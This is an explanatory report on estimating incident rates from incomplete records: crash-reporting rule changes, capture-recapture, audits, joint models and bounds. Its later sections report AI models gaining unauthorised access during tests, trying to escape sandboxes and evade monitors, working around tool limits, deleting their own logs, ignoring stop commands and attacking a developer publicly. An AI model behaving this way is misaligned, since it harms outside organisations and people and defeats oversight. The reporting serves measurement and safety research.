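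### Comparing crash records before and after the change

NHTSA publishes the records from before and after 16 June 2025 in separate files with different data fields. It also now sorts crashes in its charts by the type of system that was engaged. Previously, it sorted them by whether the company had described the vehicle as equipped with an automated driving system, but companies had sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse. An analyst who joins the files without allowing for these changes may see a break in the series that has nothing to do with safety.

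The totals quoted earlier allow only a rough comparison of driverless-car incidents between the two halves of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,021 incidents for the whole year, and Wiacek counted 434 light-vehicle crashes in the first half. Wiacek's figure for 2024 was about 8% below theirs. Adjusting for this difference gives about 470 incidents in the first half of 2025 and 550 in the second, a rise of about 17%.

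Driverless mileage probably grew much faster. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that it more than tripled from 2024 to 2025, which would be about 80% every half-year if growth was steady. Incidents per mile would then have fallen by about a third between the two halves of 2025. This is only a rough estimate of the rule's effect, because the cars may also have become safer and the mileage figures are uncertain.

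A better method is to count separately the crashes that were reportable under both sets of rules. For driverless cars, these are crashes with a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a struck pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or a tow-away. A fall in minor records relative to these serious crashes could then be used to estimate the effect of the new rules. For example, if there were four minor records for every serious one before June 2025 and two afterwards, the new rules probably removed about half of the minor records. This assumes that the true ratio of minor to serious crashes stayed the same.

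The number of reports may rise considerably despite the narrower rules. In its paperwork estimates, NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable driverless-car crashes a year, roughly five times the total that Mengesha and colleagues give for 2025. It also expects 3,704 reports a year of Level 2 crashes, which it says matches what it has received under the revised rules. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which could change the definitions again.

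### Manufacturers that learn of more crashes

The Level 2 records are hard to compare across manufacturers even when the rules stay the same. NHTSA warns that manufacturers with better telemetry learn of more crashes and so may report more. Other manufacturers can miss a reportable crash even when the owner complains, because the owner may not mention that the assistance system was on.

Suppose two manufacturers each have 1,000 reportable crashes a year. The first learns of 90% of them through telemetry and files 900 reports, while the second learns of 20% from its customers and files 200. The first looks four and a half times as dangerous despite having the same number of crashes.

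This bias can also create a false trend. If the second manufacturer installs the better telemetry in new cars, which replace a tenth of its original fleet each year, its reporting probability rises from 20% to 27% in the first year. Its reports increase by 35%, from 200 to 270, with no change in crashes. After five years it would file 550 reports a year, and the recorded crash rate would nearly triple even if an analyst had perfect mileage data.

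A manufacturer may learn from telemetry almost immediately that an airbag deployed, but not whether anyone was hurt, and NHTSA doesn't require it to investigate further. The injury count can therefore be too low even when the crash count is accurate.

Because of these differences, NHTSA warns that the data "should not be assumed to be statistically representative of all crashes".

### The AIID's dip in 2022

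The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute this to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents, but they give no yearly counts or other evidence. They were business students at George Washington University writing on the AIID's blog, so the explanation doesn't come from the database's editors.

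Their explanation is plausible. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the AIID gained many more reports in 2023. If collection was unusually low in 2022, an analyst who uses that year as the baseline will overestimate how much incidents grew after the release.

The dip may not appear in counts of incidents. The forecasters who projected AIID totals to 2030 later counted 98 incidents for 2022, slightly more than the 91 their method predicted from earlier years. Editors may have added missing incidents later, or the AIID may have collected fewer articles about each incident.

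The AIID's weekly snapshots could help distinguish a problem with collection from a fall in risk. If editors or contributors had less time in 2022, they should have added fewer incidents from earlier years as well as fewer new ones. A fall in risk that year would have reduced only the number of new incidents.

### What AI companies found in their own logs

AI companies keep logs of what their models do, so they can look for incidents that no journalist or user has noticed. In 2026, Anthropic searched its logs for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to work in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

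| Search | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First, disclosed in July | About 141,000 transcripts | 3 incidents |
| Second, in August | Transcripts that the first search had missed | 1 more incident |
| Third | About 481 million transcripts | The same 4, and no others as severe |

A transcript is the log of one run of a model. The first search covered transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company found the missing set of transcripts while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. For the third search, software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review.

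Even the count of four depends on how an incident is defined. One of the four consists of four separate runs in which the model attacked the same target, so an analyst could get seven by counting each run separately.

The choice of denominator matters far more. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 21 per million, whereas four in 481 million is about 0.008 per million, roughly 2,500 times lower. The rate fell because the third search added a huge number of transcripts in which an incident of this kind was unlikely or impossible, not because Claude became safer. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because all four incidents happened in tests that asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

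The third search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it was thorough. But a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The evidence is probably weaker than this calculation suggests, because Anthropic already knew what these four incidents looked like.

### Tens of thousands of episodes under review

In September 2026, the news site Axios published a much larger number. Its article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Unnamed sources gave the figure and said the total could grow well beyond it.

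The broad definition covered any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to get past a monitor or leave a sandbox (a restricted environment for testing). The total included both failed and successful attempts, in both tests and real-world use. In some of the tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. According to Mills, most of the incidents so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

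A low rate can produce tens of thousands of episodes if there are enough runs. Mills reports that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, about 1.3 million runs would produce 20,000 attempts. The 1.5% rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because the model couldn't complete those tasks without leaving the sandbox.

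In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in four categories:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

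Anthropic says the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable, but it makes it harder for database editors to tell whether a later news story is about the same case.

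These searches increased the number of known incidents but did not change how often incidents happened. The fourth cybersecurity incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. If an analyst dates incidents by disclosure, searches like these will produce a spike in the months when companies publish their results.

The size of the spike would also depend on how editors group the cases. They could add the reported investigation as one composite entry or try to document every episode separately. Twenty thousand separate entries would be more than ten times the AIID's collection in September 2026, and most of them would not meet any threshold that requires actual harm.

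### When a reporting duty begins

When a legal duty to report begins, the expected count in a database that depends on that duty rises from zero to E × λ × p. The rate ratio between the two periods is undefined because the earlier rate is zero, and the increase does not show whether risk has changed.

Reports can also show a false trend in the first few years, while companies learn what to report. Suppose 100 serious incidents happen every year, and companies report 20% of them in the first year, 50% in the second and 80% in the third. The database would receive 20, 50 and 80 reports, and a Poisson regression with a log-linear trend would estimate growth of about 90% a year, although the number of incidents never changed.

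Comparing calendar-year totals can exaggerate the rise further. The EU's postponed reporting duty for the first group of high-risk systems begins on 2 December 2027, so 2027 will have 30 days of reporting and 2028 will have 366. If reports arrive at a steady pace, the 2028 total will be about 12 times the 2027 total. More systems come under the duty in August 2028, which will increase the difference. Dividing each year's reports by the number of months the duty was in force would correct for the short first year, but not for the added systems or companies' learning.

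Companies seem to need time to learn how to report crashes under NHTSA's order. In 2026 NHTSA lowered its estimate of the work that reporting takes, partly because most of the companies had more than five years of experience and established procedures. The crash totals can't confirm this, because the fleets grew over the same years.

The list of companies that must report can also change after a law or order takes effect. NHTSA's order applied to 106 named companies in May 2026, and NHTSA expects to add about four a year. When it adds a company that was already operating, that company's crashes enter the database from then on, and the total rises even if nobody is driving more. To avoid this, an analyst can compare only companies that had to report throughout the period and track newcomers separately.

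These start-up effects could mislead a regulator that uses automatic triggers. Abraham and colleagues suggest that authorities could use the phases they define to decide when to tighten supervision under the EU's AI Act and California's reporting laws. Under their rules, any series that has recently risen steeply enough is classed as in "rapid expansion", whatever its level. A new reporting duty could put many types of incident in that phase within months. Abraham and colleagues do call for expert judgement and exposure data alongside the rules, and an expert who knew when the duty began could discount the initial rise.

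Policies that encourage disclosure are also meant to increase the number of records. Abraham and colleagues recommend legal protection for companies that report near misses. If that works, the number will rise because companies are disclosing more, and a regulator that treats every rise as a sign of danger would give them a reason to stop disclosing.

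## Estimating the share of incidents that go unrecorded

To estimate the number of incidents from the number of records, an analyst needs the reporting probability p. It can't be calculated from the counts alone, but there are four main ways to estimate it using outside information.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | A complete set of incidents from another source | p for incidents like those in the set | Other incidents are easier or harder to find |
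| Two lists | Two databases and a way to match their entries | The total number of incidents | Both databases miss the same incidents |
| Joint model | Counts from many places, variables for risk and reporting, and a prior for p | p and the number of incidents in each place | The prior is wrong, or a variable is in the wrong equation |
| Bounds | The lowest and highest plausible p | A range for the rate | The range is too wide to use |

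### Audits

In an audit, the analyst takes incidents from another source and checks whether each one is in the database. Suppose an insurer has paid 50 claims for serious harm involving chatbots, and 10 of these incidents are in the database. The estimate of p is 20%, with an exact 95% interval of 10% to 34%. This interval works like the exact Poisson interval, but uses the binomial distribution because the number of matches can't exceed 50.

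If the database has 40 records of such incidents for a year with 10 million chatbot sessions, the rate is

40 / (0.2 × 10) = 20 incidents per million sessions

Both the 40 and the 20% are uncertain. On a logarithmic scale, their variances approximately add up:

variance of log(rate) ≈ 1 / records + (1 − p) / matches = 1/40 + 0.8/10 = 0.105

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.324. Dividing and multiplying 20 by e^(1.96 × 0.324) gives a 95% interval of 11 to 38 per million. If p were known to be exactly 20%, the interval would be 14 to 27 per million.

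The audit contributes about three-quarters of the variance, so a larger audit would narrow the interval more than a larger database would. Four times as many claims with the same share of matches would narrow it to 13–30, while four times as many records at the same rate would narrow it only to 11–36.

The bigger danger is that the audited incidents differ from the rest. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, cites New Zealand researchers who linked hospital and police records. The police had recorded fewer than two-thirds of the vehicle occupants admitted to hospital after crashes, and the share varied with age, severity of injury and length of stay. An analyst who applied that share to people with only bruises would probably overestimate p.

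Insurance claims could mislead in the same way. Suppose a database records 60% of severe incidents and 10% of milder ones. If 80% of claims are for severe incidents, an audit of the claims gives a p of 50%. But if only 20% of all incidents are severe, the true p is 20%, and using the audit's figure would understate the overall incident rate by a factor of 2.5. Estimating p separately for each level of severity fixes this but takes a larger audit.

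Surveys of victims can also be used to estimate how many incidents go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. In 2025 the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. If about one in 20 victims of this fraud complained, there were about 1.24 million victims.

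The figure of 1.24 million is very rough. The average reported loss was about $117,000, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than victims of ordinary consumer fraud, which would make the figure too high. But the 4.8% includes complaints to any government body, not just the FBI, which would make the figure too low. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how many of the complaints involved deepfakes.

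### Auditing a company's own search

A company's logs have gaps too. Theodoro (2026) notes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that AI agents have deleted entries from their own logs, in some cases without being asked. Logs also lose entries through ordinary faults. Even with complete logs, somebody has to find the incidents in them.

*Counting the Uncounted* had a similar problem because it had only one list, the crashes involving pregnant people that a language model found in police narratives. It partly addressed this by auditing the records that the model had not flagged. The audit can find crashes that the model missed, but not crashes that the police never recorded.

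For rare incidents, such an audit needs a very large sample. Anthropic's largest search for unauthorised access by its models left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If reviewers read 3,000 of these at random and found nothing, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one incident per 1,000 transcripts, or 472,000 missed incidents. To lower that limit to 100 missed incidents, they would have to read about 14 million transcripts and still find nothing. A company can learn more from the same number of transcripts by sampling mainly from runs in which an incident was possible, such as those with internet access.

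### Estimating the total from two lists

Without a complete set of incidents, researchers can sometimes use two incomplete databases to estimate the share that go unrecorded. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and check how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose N incidents happened. The first database has n₁ of them, the second has n₂, and m are in both. If the databases are independent, the first should contain the same share of the second's incidents as it does of all incidents:

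m / n₂ = n₁ / N

Rearranging gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If two databases contain 60 and 40 incidents and share 20, N is 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. Together they contain 80 different incidents, so 40 are missing from both. The calculation is an audit of the first database, with the second as the sample. The first contains 20 of the second's 40 incidents, so its p is 50%.

The estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small. By chance, the databases might have shared 15 or 25 incidents instead of 20. An overlap of 15 raises the estimate by 40, to 160, but an overlap of 25 lowers it by only 24, to 96. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero.

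Chapman's correction removes nearly all of this bias. If the second database is a random draw of n₂ incidents from N, the probability of m shared incidents is

P(m) = C(n₁, m) × C(N − n₁, n₂ − m) / C(N, n₂)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Dividing C(n₁, m) by m + 1 gives C(n₁ + 1, m + 1) / (n₁ + 1). With that substitution, adding up over all values of m gives, almost exactly,

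average of 1 / (m + 1) = (N + 1) / ((n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1))

Therefore (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) averages N + 1, and Chapman's estimate subtracts the extra 1:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, this is 61 × 41 / 21 − 1 = 118. The usual 95% interval runs from about 90 to 146.

### Incidents that neither list could include

Suppose that both databases rely on newspapers, and that another 120 incidents happened that no newspaper reported. The true total is then 240. The databases still have 60 and 40 incidents and share 20, so the estimate is still 120, half the true total. The interval of 90 to 146 also excludes the true total, because it allows only for chance.

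If the databases had sampled all 240 incidents independently, they would have shared about 10. They share 20 because both draw only from incidents that reach a newspaper. Statisticians call this positive dependence, and it makes the estimate too low.

The estimate can be too low even when every incident has some chance of being recorded. Suppose two databases each independently record 60% of 100 prominent incidents and 5% of 100 obscure ones. On average, each has 65 incidents, and they share about 36. The estimate from this overlap is about 117, but the true total is 200. Estimating the two groups separately would solve the problem in principle, but the databases would share an average of only 0.25 obscure incidents, far too few for a usable estimate.

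Human rights researchers face the same problem when they count killings. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) explains that lists of killings favour well-known victims and killings in cities, in daylight and in front of witnesses. An official US study had used two databases to estimate that police committed about 7,427 homicides over eight years, or 928 a year. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* objected that a prominent victim would probably be in both databases, and that the databases might share some sources.

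Ball and Lum then adjusted the figure in *How many police homicides in the US?*, using the dependence between lists of homicides in several other countries. The result was about 1,250 police homicides a year, according to *Correction* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017). That is 35% above the official estimate. The adjustment assumes that US lists depend on each other about as much as the foreign ones did, which nobody can check from the US data.

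### A news-based list and death certificates

Two-list estimates can work well when the lists have different sources and at least one is nearly complete. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared official death certificates with *The Guardian*'s database of people killed by US police in 2015, which relied on news reports.

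| | On death certificates as a police killing | Not on death certificates as a police killing |
|---|---|---|
| In *The Guardian*'s database | 487 | 599 |
| Not in *The Guardian*'s database | 36 | 44 (estimated) |

The estimate of 44 deaths missed by both sources is 599 × 36 / 487. It brings the estimated total to 1,166 deaths, with a 95% interval of 1,153 to 1,184. *The Guardian* had recorded about 93% of these deaths, and death certificates correctly identified only 45%.

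The lists are not fully independent, because journalists and coroners both get information from the police. If being on one list doubled the odds of being on the other, the estimate of missing deaths would rise from 44 to 89. The estimated total would rise by only 4%, to 1,211, because *The Guardian* had found most of the deaths. In the example with 60 and 40 incidents, the same dependence would raise the total by a third. The method is therefore least reliable in the cases where analysts need it most, when databases miss most incidents.

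Feldman and colleagues also mention that several news-based databases of police killings contain nearly identical cases. An analyst who compared two of them would have concluded that hardly any deaths were missing. Comparing *The Guardian*'s database with death certificates revealed 36 deaths that the newspaper had missed, and implied another 44.

### Why two AI incident databases are not enough

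The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor are a poor pair for estimating how many incidents go unrecorded, because both rely on news coverage. An incident that no journalist covers is unlikely to enter either. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably share many of their sources, though not all.

Incidents involving chatbots and self-harm show how large the error in a two-list estimate could be. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AIID and three in the OECD's monitor. Even if the databases shared only one case, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be 18 and Chapman's would be 13. Mengesha and colleagues separately estimate that there were about 4 million harmful conversations that year. That figure is uncertain, but not by enough to explain a roughly 200,000-fold difference. The two-list method estimates only how many cases could have made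 the news, which excludes almost all of these conversations.

A third list can help if it comes from a different kind of source. Analysts can then estimate the dependence between each pair of lists, although they must still make an assumption about how all three interact. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that the AIAAIC Repository also relies mainly on news and trade media, so adding it would not help much.

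Some other pairs would probably be closer to independent.

| Pair | Why they are less dependent | What could still connect them |
|---|---|---|
| AIID and California's driverless-car collision reports | Companies must report a collision whether or not a journalist covers it | Journalists may learn of a crash from the company's report |
| Insurance claims and news coverage | A customer can claim without any publicity | Lawsuits produce both; confidential settlements do the opposite |
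| A chatbot company's logs and hospital records | Software searches one, doctors fill in the other | Severe or explicit cases are easier to find in both |

Confidential settlements would create negative dependence. If incidents in the insurer's files were less likely to reach the news, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

The Californian reports should be nearly complete for the companies they cover, so an analyst could use them to audit the AIID. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly totals of the two sources, but for an audit the analyst would have to look up individual collisions in the AIID. Given the AIID's intended scope, it would be best to start with crashes that injured someone.

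Errors in matching incidents across databases also distort the estimate. If the analyst fails to recognise 5 of the 20 shared incidents as matches, the estimate rises from 120 to 160. Allmendinger and colleagues merged entries from three databases using shared AIID identifiers and article links, then compared dates and wording. When in doubt, they kept entries separate, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. That is reasonable for building a collection, but it would push a two-list estimate upwards.

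In the same study, Allmendinger and colleagues also compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies make to the US securities regulator. They found disclosures for about half of the incidents, but they matched by type of risk, so a general warning about inaccurate chatbots could count as disclosing a particular chatbot's mistake. The result therefore doesn't measure how many of the individual incidents appear in the filings.

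Companies reported only 33 of the databases' 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. This low share is not surprising, since companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. It doesn't measure how many incidents the databases miss, because the researchers started with incidents in the databases and looked for them in the filings. To check the databases for gaps, they would have to start with incidents in the filings and look for them in the databases.

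### A test with a known total

Researchers can rarely check a two-list estimate, because they don't know the true total. Theodoro avoided this problem by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents on a test system that counted every action. Two ordinary logs also recorded the actions, but through relay programs that Theodoro shut down together for 15 to 45 seconds in each run. A third record came from the system's final state, such as changed files and sent messages, so it missed actions that the agents had later overwritten or undone.

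Each run had between 316 and 353 actions. With only the two logs, the 95% interval from Chapman's method contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs, because both logs had lost actions during the same outage. When Theodoro combined the logs into one list and used the final state as the second list, Chapman's interval contained the true number in 250 runs. A wider interval that allowed for actions being lost in blocks contained it in 269.

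Theodoro excluded 23 other runs for technical faults. Counting all of them as failures gives 269 out of 300 for the wider interval, or 90%, which is somewhat lower but still far better than 10%.

An analyst could not have found the best method by choosing the narrowest interval. The estimates from the two logs were almost always wrong, but their typical interval was the narrowest, at about 4 actions wide compared with 32 for the best method.

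Matching records by description also made the intervals less reliable. In one of Theodoro's earlier simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time when records had exact identifiers, but 40% of the time when the analyst matched them by what the action had done. Records in incident databases mostly have to be matched by description, although a crash's date and street narrow the possibilities more than a description of a chatbot's mistake does.

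### Modelling incidents and reporting together

Audits and two-list estimates usually give one p for a whole database. A joint model can estimate how p varies between places. Stoner and colleagues built one for tuberculosis in Brazil, using yearly case counts from 557 small regions for 2012 to 2014. The first equation describes the true number of cases:

log(expected cases) = log(population) + a + social conditions + regional differences

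The social conditions include unemployment and crowding. The second equation describes reporting:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + speed of treatment + random variation

Speed of treatment is the share of patients who start treatment within a day. The counts help compare regions, but they provide little information about the average p, because raising a and lowering b can leave the expected number of recorded cases unchanged.

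Information about the average has to come from the prior for b. Stoner and colleagues based it on the World Health Organization's detection rates for Brazil, which had intervals of 78–100% for 2012, 73–99% for 2013 and 75–100% for 2014. They combined these into a normal distribution for b with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.4, which puts p between 77% and 94%. To be safe, they widened the standard deviation to 0.6, which puts p between 70% and 96%.

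Stoner and colleagues chose the wider prior because of simulations in which they knew the true number of cases. When the prior was narrow and centred far from the true p, the 95% intervals for the number of cases often did not contain the true number. The model still worked well when the prior was only moderately wrong. In one example, the prior was centred on 65% and the true average p was 50%, but the estimate moved towards 50% and the predicted case numbers were good. They conclude that the prior should be informative but not too strong.

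Complete counts from some regions reduced the uncertainty more than a tighter prior did. The predictions also depended on whether each variable was put in the equation for cases or the one for reporting. When the researchers deliberately swapped a variable that affected cases with one that affected reporting, the predictions were worse than with no variables at all.

The fitted model suggests that Brazil may have missed tens of thousands of cases a year. Regions where fewer than 10% of patients started treatment within a day reported a share of cases about two-thirds as large as regions where more than 90% did. The estimate of missed cases depends heavily on the prior, and the comparison between regions depends on it less. The model fits the recorded counts very well, with 99.6% of them inside its 95% prediction intervals. But a different p with a different number of cases could fit almost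 as well, so the good fit is not evidence that the prior was right.

An AI version would need several things that incident databases don't yet provide:

- counts for many places or products, with the exposure of each
- variables that affect risk but not reporting, such as weather for driverless cars
- variables that affect reporting but not risk, perhaps the number of local journalists
- an audit on which to base the prior, or some places with complete counts

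Driverless cars come closest to having the data a joint model needs. An analyst could model news records by city and month, and treat California's compulsory reports as complete counts for the same kinds of crash. But the AIID had only 75 driverless-car incidents in over ten years, too few to show most of the variation between cities in the share of incidents recorded. Chatbots lack both exposure data, which would measure how much they are used, and an audit to check the news records against. A joint model with a guessed prior would therefore mostly return the guess.

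### Bounds on the rate

Sometimes an analyst can defend a range for p but not a single value. The rate then lies between two limits:

records / (p_max × E) and records / (p_min × E)

With 40 records from 10 million sessions, and a probability p between 5% and 50% that an incident is recorded, the rate is between 8 and 80 incidents per million sessions. This range ignores random variation in the number of records. Accounting for it with the exact Poisson interval for 40 events (28.6 to 54.5) widens the range to between 5.7 and 109.

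Economists call this partial identification, an approach associated with Charles Manski. A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions restrict it to a range, but even unlimited data of the same kind couldn't narrow it to one value. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists Manski's bounds among the methods researchers could apply to incident databases.

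The range alone gives no reason to prefer its midpoint. An analyst who reports 44 per million because it is halfway between 8 and 80 is making an unstated assumption about p.

Manski's approach starts with the weakest assumptions and adds stronger ones step by step, so readers can see what each contributes. The table applies this approach to the 40 records, leaving out chance variation.

| Assumption | Range for p | Incidents per million sessions |
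|---|---|---|
| Every record is a separate, real incident | Above 0%, up to 100% | At least 4 |
| The database also records at least one incident in 50 | 2% to 100% | 4 to 200 |
| It also misses at least half | 2% to 50% | 8 to 200 |
| The audit of 50 claims applies to all incidents | 10% to 34% | 12 to 40 |

Even the first assumption can be wrong. If 10 of the 40 records are duplicates or false allegations, the lower limit drops from 4 to 3. The last row gives the narrowest range, but that range is reliable only if insured incidents are like the others.

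Bounds can also correct a two-list estimate. The analyst sets limits on the odds ratio instead of assuming independence. This ratio is how many times greater the odds of being in one database are for incidents that are in the other. The analyst then multiplies the number estimated to be missing from both databases under independence by this ratio. In the example with 60 and 40 incidents, a ratio between 1 and 4 gives between 40 and 160 missing incidents, and a total of 120 to 240. The true total of 240 is at the very top of this range, and the analyst would have had no basis in the two lists for choosing 4 as the upper limit.

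Theodoro tried such limits on the 277 test runs. Allowing a ratio of up to 1.5 raised the number of correct intervals from 250 to 271 and increased their average width from 24 to 40 actions. Theodoro chose the limits after seeing the results. These lists were also close to independent on average, but for two databases built from news reports, a limit of 1.5 would be far too low.

### When to give no estimate

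Mengesha and colleagues say the analyst should give no estimate if the experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, or if the experts can't agree on a range. They treat the lack of an estimate as a finding, because it shows that the available evidence isn't enough to establish even the rough scale of the problem.

Under this rule, a range of 2% to 100% for p is barely acceptable because its limits differ by a factor of 50, but a range of 0.1% to 50% is too wide because its limits differ by a factor of 500. Uncertainty about exposure widens the range for the rate further. If p is known within a factor of 10 and exposure within a factor of 20, the rate is known only within a factor of 200.

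For example, campaigners have documented only a few wrongful arrests a year in the United States after a false match by facial recognition. The other available figure is about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years. Mengesha and colleagues note that these figures are four orders of magnitude apart, and they decline to estimate the number of wrongful arrests. Even 60,000 isn't an upper limit, because state and local police run most searches, and nobody systematically counts them.

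Mengesha and colleagues' second rule is to report no trend from incidents counted directly from a database if either period has fewer than three matching entries. The AIID has only two entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2024, too few to report a trend under this rule. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless mention the rise in AIID entries as consistent with their main estimate, which comes from other data.

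A factor of 100 is a generous limit. A range of 4 to 390 incidents per million would meet it, but an insurer that loses money above 50 per million couldn't use that range to set a price. The same range would be enough for an insurer that can afford 500. It therefore makes sense to identify the rate at which the decision would change, then check whether the whole range lies on one side of it.

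## Deciding whether a recorded trend is real

Analysts who can't estimate how often incidents happen may still be able to tell whether incidents are becoming more frequent. If the reporting probability p was the same in two periods, it cancels from the ratio of their recorded rates, however low it is.

The task is therefore to find out whether p stayed constant. Several checks can show that p changed, or put a bound on how much it could have changed, but none can prove that it stayed constant.

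### Severe incidents and minor ones

The easiest check is to split the records by severity. The most serious events rarely go unrecorded, so better reporting mostly adds minor ones. If risk is rising at every level of severity, the most serious events should become more common too.

Reported US tornadoes, for example, rose from about 600 a year in the 1950s to about 1,200 in the 2000s (Verbout, Brooks and colleagues, 2006, *Evolution of the U.S. Tornado Database*). Most of the growth was in the weakest class, F0, which may do little more than break branches. The number rated F1 or above stayed roughly level. A real doubling of the danger would have raised both counts. Better detection is the more likely explanation, since more people lived where tornadoes strike, more volunteers watched for them, and forecasters could use Doppler radar to work out where to look for damage.

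Comparing minor and severe records, as with NHTSA's new threshold, also gives a rough estimate of how much reporting changed. If minor records tripled, severe records grew by 20%, and the risk of both grew equally, then reporting of minor incidents rose by a factor of about 3 / 1.2 = 2.5.

A count of severe events is a reliable guide to the trend only if severity is graded the same way throughout. Officials rate a tornado by the damage it leaves, but they rated older tornadoes long afterwards from newspaper accounts, which seems to have made those ratings too high. The number rated F2 or above therefore appears to fall over the decades, and an analyst who looked only at that series could conclude that tornadoes had become weaker.

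For AI, the main difficulty is that few incidents are serious enough that someone always records them. A fatal robotaxi crash probably is, but a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot may go unrecorded, because a relative has to find the conversation and connect it with the death. Counts of the incidents that are always recorded are therefore small, which makes the ratio between one year and the next very uncertain. If a database has three of them one year and six the next, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.4 to 12.

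### Control series

A control series counts something that reaches the database in the same way as the incidents but doesn't depend on the same risk. If both series grow equally, a change in reporting is enough to explain the growth. If the incidents grow faster, the analyst divides one growth factor by the other:

adjusted growth = growth in incident records / growth in control records

A control can rule out only changes in reporting that also affect it. For news reports of robotaxi crashes, the control could be reports of ordinary car crashes of similar severity in the same newspapers. Those reports would also increase if the papers hired more local reporters, but not if the reporters just became more interested in robotaxis.

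### The Loss of Control Observatory's study

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used control series in *Scheming in the wild*, the study that introduced the Loss of Control Observatory's method. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project. The researchers wanted real-world examples of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers didn't intend. They also counted related behaviour that was only covert or only unintended, such as deleting files against instructions.

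The researchers searched the social network X for posts that named an AI product, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. Language models then did most of the sorting.

| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a quick screening flagged as possible evidence (the study's "transcripts") | 183,420 |
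| Posts with clear evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

A post counts as "clear evidence" if Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 gives it a score of at least 5 out of 9. For a 5, the post must include a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that scheming, or something like it, explains better than an ordinary error does. In a trial on 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts' scores agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.77 against 0.70).

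Merging duplicates mattered because 112 of the 895 posts described the same case, in which an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) deleted and archived emails in a user's inbox and ignored several commands to stop. However, the software sometimes merged posts about different events. For example, it combined six posts about Claude deleting data that, on inspection, described six separate events.

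Most of the 698 incidents were mild or only partly documented. The score was 5 for 516 of them, 6 for 152, 7 for 29 and 8 for one. In the highest-scoring incident, volunteers maintaining a widely used programming library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking one of them by name.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a factor of 4.9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested this rise in several ways, including a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every day in the first period with every day in the last. The later day had more incidents in about 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs, counting a tie as half. If nothing had changed, a result this lopsided would occur about five times in a trillion.

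They also fitted a Poisson regression to the daily counts, which gave growth of about 47% a month. The estimate fell to about 27% a month when they controlled for the number of flagged posts and the number of negative posts about AI. Growth was still statistically significant when they switched to a negative binomial model (p = 0.006).

These tests rule out chance, but they don't show that AI systems became more likely to scheme, and the authors don't claim they do. The authors say that more capable models, wider use of agents and changes in reporting are other possible explanations. To calculate a true rate, they say, they would need the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't. They also warn that some screenshots may be fake, that X over-represents programmers and AI enthusiasts, and that many apparent schemes may be failures to follow instructions.

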